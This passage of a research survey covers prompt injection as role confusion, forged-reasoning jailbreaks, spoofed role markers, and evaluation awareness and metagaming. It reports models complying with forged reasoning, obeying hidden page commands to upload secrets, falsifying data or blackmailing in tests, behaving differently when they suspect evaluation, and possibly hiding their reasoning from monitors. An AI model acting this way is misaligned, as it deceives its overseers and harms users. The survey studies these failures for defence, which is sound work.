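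These checks also burden honest users. An independent tester can't join the middle tier, whatever their record. A small firm without a recognised credential needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. Applicants have to prove their identity, and most must let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, so it may turn some applicants away for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Even after approval, the safeguards may still block permitted work.

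Verification also depends on the account being secure. For a month in spring 2026, an activist attacked European political organisations using only stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Anthropic's lowest tier requires access keys to expire within seven days and will ban them on 15 December 2026. The higher tiers already ban them.

### Account records and limits for everyone

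Monitoring patterns across an account is easier on honest users, because most of them never have to prove anything. It can also connect the pieces of a project that an attacker has split up. Many honest testers scan a server, but few probe 30 unrelated organisations at several requests per second. This kind of evidence exposed the 2025 campaign, though only after it had begun.

The provider has to keep records of what people ask, which reduces their privacy. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI also offers some customers zero retention, which protects confidential work but can help people hide misuse. Anthropic found one platform using a zero-retention service to conceal requests made by virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.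 After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days.

Anthropic concluded from cases like this that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities. Xu and colleagues point out that identical text doesn't rule out an answer that is both safe and useful, such as an explanation without the actionable steps. Whether to give an answer depends on its likely benefit $B$ to an honest user, its likely harm $C$ in the hands of an attacker, and the probability $p$ that the user is an attacker. Answering is worthwhile if

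$$(1 - p)\,B > p\,C$$

If $p$ is 1%, a refusal is justified only when the harm is at least 99 times the benefit. A provider that can't learn more about $p$ can still choose an answer with a lower $C$.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examined such answers using harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks. Models were safer when they turned an ambiguous request into a safer task, but giving only general information about the original topic was not enough. Substituting a safer task requires no identification or stored records, but it also gives honest users less. A tester who has to prove to a client that a flaw is exploitable gets little from a list of affected versions and would still need verified access.

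## Injected text that the model takes for a trusted speaker

A provider knows the source of each passage in a conversation because its own software puts the passages there, whereas it can't check a user's stated purpose from the text alone. If a model treats a command on a web page as an order from its user, the provider can show that the model is wrong about who is speaking. This makes prompt injection a good case for testing whether a model's false internal representation of its situation leads to harmful behaviour.

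### Role labels in a single stream of text

A chat window shows messages from separate speakers, but the model receives a single string of tokens containing the operator's instructions, the user's messages, web page text, and the model's own earlier reasoning and answers. To keep these apart, the software marks where each message starts and ends and labels it with a role.

| Role | Where the text comes from | How the model should treat it |
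|---|---|---|
| System | The developer or operator | As rules that outrank the user's requests |
| User | The person using the model | As instructions, within those rules |
| Reasoning | The model's chain of thought | As its own conclusions, to act on |
| Assistant | The model's earlier answers | As what it has already told the user |
| Tool | Web pages, files, program output | As information, never as orders |

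The instruction hierarchy determines which source a model should follow when instructions conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection as one way this hierarchy can fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that if models followed the hierarchy strictly, text in a retrieved document could not override even a simple system message.

The markers between messages are special tokens that only the software can insert. If an attacker types the same characters, the model receives them as ordinary text. The model's input therefore always contains enough information to work out the true role of every passage.

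A model could resist an injected command because it recognises that tool output has no authority, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that current models rely mainly on the resemblance. They point out that models with nearly perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against people who keep adapting their attacks. They attribute these failures to "role confusion", in which models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, so text that imitates a trusted role gains that role's authority.

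### Reading the role from internal states

Ordinary conversations are bad training data for a probe that detects roles, because each role's label appears alongside a typical style. User messages tend to be questions, and a model's reasoning reads like hurried notes. A probe trained on such data could learn to identify the style instead of the role.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text per model and placing each one under five different labels, so that only the label's effect could help the probe tell the versions apart. They excluded the states of the label tokens and added filler text so that the probe could not infer the role from position. For each token's internal state, usually from a middle layer, the probe computes one linear score per role and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A passage's reasoning score is the average probability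 of "reasoning" across its tokens, and the scores for the other roles are calculated the same way.

They applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had a reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. When they removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% again, and its user score was only 2%.

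The probe was trained only to detect how labels change the model's internal state. Its response to unlabelled text therefore suggests that writing in the style of reasoning changes the state in much the same way as the reasoning label does.

A larger test used 200 real conversations and four open models. The next table gives average scores for user-written text, first under its correct label and then under the tool label, as in an injection.

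| Model | User score, labelled user | User score, labelled tool | Tool score, labelled tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool label lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the label determined the score, it would have fallen to nearly zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal space, but this is too strong. The label shifted every score in the expected direction, and the probe could learn to tell labels apart on neutral text only because they affect the model's internal states.

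The results for reasoning may also apply to fewer models than those for user text. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested clearly separated user text from its own answers, but fewer had a clearly separate reasoning role. They describe gpt-oss-20b as unusually good in this respect.

### Forged reasoning

A model normally acts on its own reasoning without checking it. Ye and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They had a second model write a passage that sounded like the target model's reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed, then put the passage in the user's message.

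They tried this on 313 harmful requests and six OpenAI models: two gpt-oss models, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. Forged reasoning raised the average for these six models to about 60%. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, 17 to 52% on the GPT-5 models, and 74 to 92% on three models from other developers.

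In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked 0 to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With forged reasoning added to the page, it worked 56 to 70% of the time. In the example Ye and colleagues show, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

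Two variations help explain why the forgery works. When the forged passage gave an absurd justification for the request, based on some trivial fact about the user, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. The quality of the argument therefore seems to have made little difference. When the passage kept its argument but lost the style of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%, with a drop in every model.

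Ye and colleagues also changed one aspect of the style at a time.

| Change to the forged passage | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| Most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Sentence structure | 42% | 26% |
| All stylistic features | 20% | 10% |

The values in the two columns fall together, and sentence structure has the largest effect. The exact figures are less reliable than this pattern. Ye and colleagues attribute the table to gpt-oss-20b, but 61% and 10% are the averages for all six models, and gpt-oss-20b's success rate in the main experiment was above 80%.

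The success rates are also for models from late 2025. By June 2026, according to the write-up, the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues think these models learned to reject passages that don't sound like their own thinking. If so, the models still identify the speaker by style. They may also have become less likely to act on their real reasoning, which would make the chain of thought a poorer guide to what a model will do.

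A model can also confuse roles without an attacker. The write-up describes a known pattern in which Claude models write something that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as the user's instruction. An agent that does this could in effect approve its own actions.

### What the probe results add

The style experiment changed the style and kept the argument, so it shows that style affects compliance, but not how. The style may lead the model to misread who is speaking and therefore comply. But a passage that sounds like reasoning in favour of an answer may also make an answer the most natural continuation, whoever the model takes the speaker to be. In that case, the probe would respond to the style, but what it measures wouldn't affect whether the model complies.

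Ye and colleagues found that the probe's score, measured before the model writes anything, predicts whether an attempt will succeed. Over 626 attempts with forged reasoning, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. However, those attempts included both original and rewritten passages, and the originals had higher scores and worked more often. The trend would therefore appear even if the score itself had no effect on success.

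Their test on ordinary injections is more informative. It used 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b and one fixed command, placed in 212 different surroundings. Some surroundings stated that the command came from the user, some attributed it to a tool or to the assistant, and some gave no source. Success rose from 2% where the command had the lowest user scores to 70% where it had the highest. To separate the score from the stated source, they fitted

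$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the attack succeeds and $U$ is the user score, from 0 to 1. $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the surrounding text attributes the command to the user and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{tool}}$ works the same way for a tool. With the stated source unchanged, a rise of 10 percentage points in the user score multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8. The probe therefore picks up something relevant beyond the stated source, though some other feature of the surroundings could still raise both the score and the success rate.

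Ye and colleagues never edited an internal state, which is what a direct test of the causal claim requires. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did so in Qwen2.5-7B. They built a role direction $d$ from prompts in which the same command was either an instruction to follow or text to summarise. A probe could tell these apart with an AUROC of 0.92, even after they reversed the relation between role and quotation marks that had held in training. They then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and patched only the part of the state that lay along the role direction:

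$$h' = h + \big((h^D - h) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

Here $h$ is the original state and $h^D$ is the state from the other request. Patching only that part in layers 18 to 22 changed the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98% of 100 pairs. Patching everything else changed it in only 4 to 7%.

This shows that the direction affects what the model does, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents roles. Both requests in each pair came from the user and had the same authority, so swapping a pure role signal between them should have changed very little. The direction probably also carries information about which tool the request needs.

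The same approach was weak against realistic attacks. Across 240 runs in AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection, editing along the general role direction left the attack success rate near its starting level of 34.6%. A direction built from the difference between hijacked and unaffected runs lowered the rate to 21.2%. But that direction may represent what the model is about to do rather than who it thinks is speaking, like the refusal signal in the roleplay experiments.

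*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models use an internal mark of the speaker. The study gave 25 open models the same texts as assistant, user and system messages. In 13 models, the internal states distinguished the model's own (assistant) messages from the other two kinds. Seven of these models could also identify which messages were their own, and no model could do so without the internal mark.

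Li and colleagues then edited the internal states of six of the models. At each layer, they took the eight directions that best separated the model's own messages from user messages, and replaced the values along those directions with those from the user version. The models almost entirely stopped claiming the messages as their own. The researchers also tested a guessing game in which a model's role depended on who had written a message, though the model was never asked who wrote it. Similar edits changed which role the model took, in the models that could play the game reliably.

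One of the edited models was gpt-oss-20b, the model Ye and colleagues studied most, so labels do leave a usable trace in its internal states. Both findings can hold if style can outweigh the label when the two conflict. However, Li and colleagues used harmless texts and no attacks. A decisive experiment would edit the states of a forged passage to match those of ordinary user text, then check whether the model refuses.

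A model may correctly identify where an instruction comes from and still give it the wrong priority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, although its internal states contained a readable signal about how to resolve them. Some failures to follow the instruction hierarchy may therefore come from how a model uses information rather than from a lack of it.

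### False markers, position and stated sources

Style is only one of the cues that models use. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) combined user-like text with imitations of the markers between messages. The paper tested six commercial models on AgentDojo tasks and compared how often each model obeyed a malicious command from its real user with how often it obeyed one in tool output. This comparison matters because a model may refuse some of these commands whoever gives them.

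| Model | Obeyed, from the user | Obeyed, from tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

In four of the six, the injected command was about as effective as a real one. In the test, the attacker could insert any characters, but some real tools would filter out the false markers, so the rates may be lower in practice.

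Edelman and colleagues also tested the two cues separately by asking models which source a passage came from. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The claim that style dominates therefore holds for some models but not others.

The position of text also affects how strongly the model's internal states mark it as a system message. When Ye and colleagues put a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens into a text, its system score, measured from gpt-oss-20b's internal states, was only 5%. Unlabelled text at the beginning scored close to 100%.

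How much authority early text has depends on the model and on whether the conflicting instructions are in the same message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models, keeping the wording of the instructions fixed. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23 to 63% of the time. Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later message, while the gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's.

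Laddha and colleagues also sent an operator's policy either as a real system message or as a user message with a line of text naming the operator as its source. In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, every model followed the policy less often when it came as a real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, so the written claim about the source influenced the models more than the message's actual role did.

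*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect with facts instead of commands. All nine models in its arithmetic tests were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a tool than from a user. Describing a calculation gave a user's answer some of the tool's credibility. The hierarchy gives tools the least authority to issue commands, but models may still trust their information most. An attacker can exploit that trust without issuing any commands.

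### Training models to follow the hierarchy

One response is to train models on conflicts between sources and reward them for following the right one. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first work of this kind taught GPT-3.5 a three-level hierarchy in 2024.

OpenAI's recent results are much stronger. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini against new attacks generated during training. Its average robustness score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also became more helpful on general safety tests, which matters because a model can learn to pass hierarchy tests by refusing too much.

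These gains don't show whether the model now reads roles correctly or recognises more kinds of attack. Edelman and colleagues examined this difference by training a very small model in stages. After it had learned to hold conversations, misleading content fooled it but false markers did not. They then trained it to resist misleading content, which worked, but false markers now fooled it because it had begun to rely on the nearest role name without checking whether the marker before that name was genuine.

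They found a similar problem in Qwen3.5-27B, which was initially misled by both cues. Training against false markers worked on new examples of false markers but gave no protection from misleading content. Training against misleading content gave only slight protection from a few kinds of false marker, and none from imitations of Qwen's own format. A developer who trains against one cue therefore needs to test the others separately.

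### Separating instructions from data

Another approach is to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. Every token enters a model as a list of numbers called its embedding, which is normally the same whether the token appears in a user's request or on a web page. *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different embeddings. Developers can add this to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

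Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, go further and give each role its own stream of text. The model reads and writes all the streams in parallel, and each token $y$ in stream $s$ enters as

$$x = \text{Embed}(y) + e_s$$

where $e_s$ is a learned list of numbers that identifies the stream. An attacker who controls a web page can choose the words but can't change $e_s$. Su and colleagues report that the model resists prompt injection better as a result.

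These designs make the true source easier to read, but the model still has to learn to use it. The 2026 study of multi-level hierarchies found that a similar method, which labels each embedding with its source type, mainly changed how readily the model refused and helped it less in choosing the right instruction. Edelman and colleagues point out that published tests of such designs, including Su's, did not include false markers. We therefore don't know how well these designs resist that attack.

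*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data and don't enforce a separation between them. Its proof has three parts: the model can't reliably recover where text came from, untrusted text still enters the computation that controls the model's actions, and no finite amount of training can cover every way of rephrasing an attack.

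The first part is hard to reconcile with an argument by Edelman and colleagues, who show that a model with only two layers could in principle identify every role exactly, by finding the last genuine special token and reading the role name after it. On their account, models fail because ordinary training also rewards easier methods that work almost as well on normal conversations. The second part is harder to avoid, since an agent has to process a web page to summarise it. But a proof that perfect prevention is impossible doesn't limit how rare successful attacks could become.

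### Comparing the model's reading with the true role

Since the provider knows the true role of each passage, a monitor can look for passages to which the model assigns the wrong role. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This worked very well, because the models misattributed a passage in tool output only when it was an injection that had fooled them. But an attacker could defeat the check by including an instruction about how to answer the question. With such an instruction, Gemma 4 31B gave the correct source for nearly all of the injections that had fooled it.

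They therefore turned to role probes, which don't depend on the model's answer. They trained the probes on whole artificial conversations instead of single messages, and filled the messages with random tokens so that content could not reveal the role. The probes separated clean conversations from injected ones almost perfectly, even when the direct question had missed the injection. They also detected more attacks than probes trained on realistic injections when false alarms were limited to 1% or less.

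The training data seem to matter, because an adapted version of the original role probes had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.82 in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026). Edelman and colleagues also counted only injections that had worked at least once in eight attempts, and all of these injections relied on imitating another speaker. Their probes can't detect an injection that the model correctly reads as tool output and follows anyway.

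## How models tell a test from real use

The people running a model know whether it is in a test or in real use, but the model has to work this out from the text and tools in front of it. Evaluation awareness is a model's representation, or its statement, that it is being tested. Unlike the misreadings in earlier cases, which did harm because they were false, evaluation awareness can cause trouble even when it is correct. Developers use safety tests to predict what a model will do in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

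Evaluators therefore try to make a model mistake a test for real use, so that the results also hold outside the test. This is a well-meant form of spoofing, since it misleads the model about its setting. If the deception works on only some runs, the results mix the model's behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it doesn't.

A model can also make the opposite error and mistake real use for a test, which can cause harm outside the laboratory. The model may act carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake, as some Claude models did in 2026 when they mistook the real internet for a simulation. It may also refuse a strange but genuine request because it suspects a trick. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, Anthropic expected such refusals to be rare and considered them safer than going along with something harmful.

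### The cues

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. A larger model then sorted the explanations. Some were based on the format, such as multiple-choice options or stiff, impersonal questions. Others were based on artificial details, such as mock websites, or on recognising a question from a published test. In the rest, the model inferred from the whole situation that someone wanted to measure a particular ability. Format and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% of those given by models with around 12 billion.

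A model's explanation may not match what it computed, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer. In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This also suggests that larger models rely less on a few telltale words.

More capable models can notice that a test scenario is too convenient to be plausible. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini plays an AI agent at a fictional company. Gemini learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. The chief executive, who could intervene, is on a flight. In its reasoning, Gemini listed the affair, the deadline and the unreachable boss, and called them a classic puzzle setup.

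Telling a model outright that it is being tested also affects its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added short notes to prompts in six languages. A note calling the conversation a formal safety evaluation changed behaviour on harmful prompts more than five times as much as a note about logging responses for service quality.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement for commercial models in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. In earlier work they cite, the best score was 0.83 overall but 0.95 on tasks with tools, perhaps because files and programs give a model more to inspect.

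Style can mislead models about whether a transcript comes from a test, as it does about who is speaking. Li and colleagues gave six models coding transcripts that all came from real use. The models classified 41% of the transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as tests, compared with 53% of those written by a GPT model and 60% of those written by a Gemini model.

### Signals that models rarely mention

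Asking a model whether it is being tested draws its attention to the question, so researchers also look for signs in its internal states that it can tell a test from real use when nobody has asked.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in internal states that separates tests from real use in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025). Both prompts in a pair share a task, but one describes real use and the other an evaluation. They averaged the difference in internal states across the pairs to get the direction, then checked whether it separated real ChatGPT conversations from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model but fell below chance (0.5) at some other layers.

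The models almost never mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. The internal signal did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention testing. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than for random directions.

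Steering towards the "test" side made models mention testing more. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. The direction can therefore affect what a model says about tests. This is weaker evidence that the direction represents whether the model itself is being tested, because a direction built from prompts about evaluators might simply bring up the topic.

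The developers of Olmo publish versions from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could check when the signal appears. It was already present in the base models, before any instruction tuning. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened it and turned the direction by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger, and later stages barely changed the direction. A base model can be expected to separate exam questions from casual chat as kinds of text, so the early signal need not mean that the model represents itself as taking the exam.

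Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) covered more models in less depth in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

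They also trained probes on 35 of the models. In nearly all of them, the probe separated tests from real use better than the model's own answers did. The probes typically worked best just before the middle of the network, at a median depth of 46%.

Steering at one layer changed how well three of these models distinguished tests from real use by at most 0.017 AUROC. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers together lowered its AUROC by up to 0.123, while steering along random directions had no such effect. The three-layer steering also raised or lowered how often the model complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points.

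The two studies agree that the signal is common and that models express little of it. Their steering results differ because one measured whether a model mentions tests and the other whether it can recognise them. Steering at one layer may be enough to make a model mention tests, but its ability to recognise one probably depends on several layers, and later layers can recover the information from the rest of the prompt. As in the task-vector research, a state that can be read from a model does not necessarily control its behaviour.

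### Whether probes read the setting or the format

These probes may be using exam format as a shortcut. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by varying a prompt's format separately from whether it came from a test or a real user. A standard probe was trained on exam-style test questions and casual messages from real users. A "paired" probe was also trained on casual text from a test set and real messages that another model had rewritten as exam questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests.

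| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style test questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual text from a test set | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Casual messages from real users | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real messages rewritten as exam questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe responded to the exam layout rather than to formal tone. Rewriting the real messages in a formal tone without that layout had almost no effect on it.

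Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the setting. However, the casual test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from a single data set, and an opening line contains little to show that it is part of a test. A probe that identifies all of them may simply have learned to recognise that data set.

Nayan and colleagues used the same prompts to question models directly, and the best AUROC fell to 0.622. In a separate experiment, they paraphrased prompts from another data set, which cut one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Paraphrasing therefore degrades the internal signal much less than the model's answers. But a paraphrase keeps the topic and most of the content, so the probe could be detecting those.

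These probes are also hard to judge because a prompt's origin doesn't show how the model represented the setting. Format is evidence about the setting, so a model may represent a real message as a test when it looks like an exam question. A probe that labels the message a test would then be correct about the model's internal state, even though the message came from real use.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the symbol.

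| Condition | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real conversations (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Told it is a test | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Told it is not a test | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Steered towards "test" | 99.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Steered towards "real use" | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether detectors built on the original model could predict the symbol before it appeared. They tried ten linear probes. They also tried the Jacobian lens, which turns an internal state into probabilities for words, and activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an internal state. Across four data sets, the median AUROC was 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of the lens and 0.63 for the best version of the oracles. All three were close to guessing on one of the data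 sets.

The direction built from Hua's 16 prompt pairs, using the method Heidari and colleagues followed, had a median of only 0.49. Yet steering along it at six layers produced the large changes in the table. A direction can therefore change how a model interprets its setting without detecting that interpretation well.

These scores may understate what the detectors can do. The symbol mostly followed exam-like features rather than signs of a safety test, so a detector could have picked up awareness that the symbol missed. The extra training may also have changed the internal states that the detectors relied on. Still, these methods aren't yet reliable enough to monitor whether a model thinks it is in a test.

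### Changing behaviour through the reading

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-known case in which evaluation awareness may have made a model look safer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, describes a test of about 52,000 prompts in which the model could deceive or blackmail someone for its own benefit. The model took a deceptive action twice, but it considered the possibility of a test far more often than earlier models did. Anthropic wrote that this made the model's behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict.

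Anthropic also examined the model's internal features. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training, and that emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail activated them. When researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned testing much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

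This is evidence that the reading affected behaviour, but a feature for suspicious content probably does more than identify tests. Detecting fake or suspicious content also helps a model avoid wrongdoing in real use, so suppressing the feature could make the model less careful in general.

Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that it was not the main reason, because the model also improved in tests it had no way to tell from real use.

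Hua and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by training a model to behave differently in tests and in real use. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the model learned to write type hints (optional labels in Python code for the kind of value a variable holds) during tests but not in real use. It also learned to treat any work for a fictional evaluation company as a test. When Hua and colleagues steered the model towards "real use" during a test, it wrote fewer type hints.

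The researchers knew how the model behaved in each setting, so they could tell that steering had brought out its real-use behaviour and not some third kind. However, this model had learned an explicit rule about a harmless habit. A model that picks up evaluation awareness in ordinary training may represent it in a form that is harder to steer.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) edited the reasoning of open models to add or remove statements about testing, and Donnelly and colleagues report that the answers changed little or not at all.

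### When suspecting a test makes behaviour worse

Google DeepMind's results for Gemini contradict many researchers' assumption that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. If that assumption were right, a model would misbehave at least as much in real use as it does in tests.

The researchers used three kinds of scenario. The first was the blackmail story. The second was a set of 40 office tasks in which the model could meet a target only by doing something wrong, such as inventing missing patient records before an audit. In the third, the model had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The prompt told it not to cheat, but it could open a file containing the answer.

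A language model read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which Gemini clearly treated the situation as artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in those runs as overall. But it did so less often when it called the scenario a trap or a safety test, and more often when it called it a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In some runs it recognised an ethics test and still falsified data, apparently because it was absorbed in solving the puzzle.

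In these runs, Gemini correctly identified the scenario as artificial but often misidentified its purpose. A probe that distinguished only tests from real use would group the safety tests with the puzzles, even though the two were associated with opposite changes in behaviour.

Google DeepMind notes that this is an association in written reasoning and doesn't show that the reading caused the behaviour. Nayan and colleagues' experiments on other models make a causal link more plausible. Their 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real and to 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, by 30 percentage points in one case. In the three-layer steering experiment, steering Llama towards "evaluation" raised compliance and steering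 it towards "deployment" lowered it. These models seem to comply less when they treat an answer as having consequences, either in the real world or from a grader.

The effect on a test result is easy to calculate. If a model recognises a share $a$ of tests, and misbehaves at a rate of $q_{\text{test}}$ when it recognises one and $q_{\text{real}}$ otherwise, the test measures

$$m = a\,q_{\text{test}} + (1 - a)\,q_{\text{real}}$$

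As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and it recognises 80% of tests. If it misbehaves in only 1% of the tests it recognises, the measured rate is 2.8%. If it treats those tests as puzzles and misbehaves in 30% of them, the measured rate is 26%. The real rate is 10% in both cases, assuming the model never mistakes real use for a test. An evaluator who knows only that the model recognised most of the tests can't tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

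### Metagaming

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. The word comes from table-top games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because a model can do it without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, a model in real use might follow an instruction only because a monitor could catch it disobeying. A model that metagames can also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

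OpenAI studied part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

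The model's language also became harder to interpret. It began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and researchers found these words only by reading many transcripts. It used "training" and "evaluation" loosely, so it was often unclear which setting it thought it was in.

Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table compares the model at the end of the period OpenAI studied with the released version.

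| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| A quiz where high scores lead to loss of abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| A log with values over the permitted limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI says the apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing its metagaming down. Training a model directly against such reasoning could have the same result. OpenAI is therefore checking new detection methods on cases where the reasoning is still visible.

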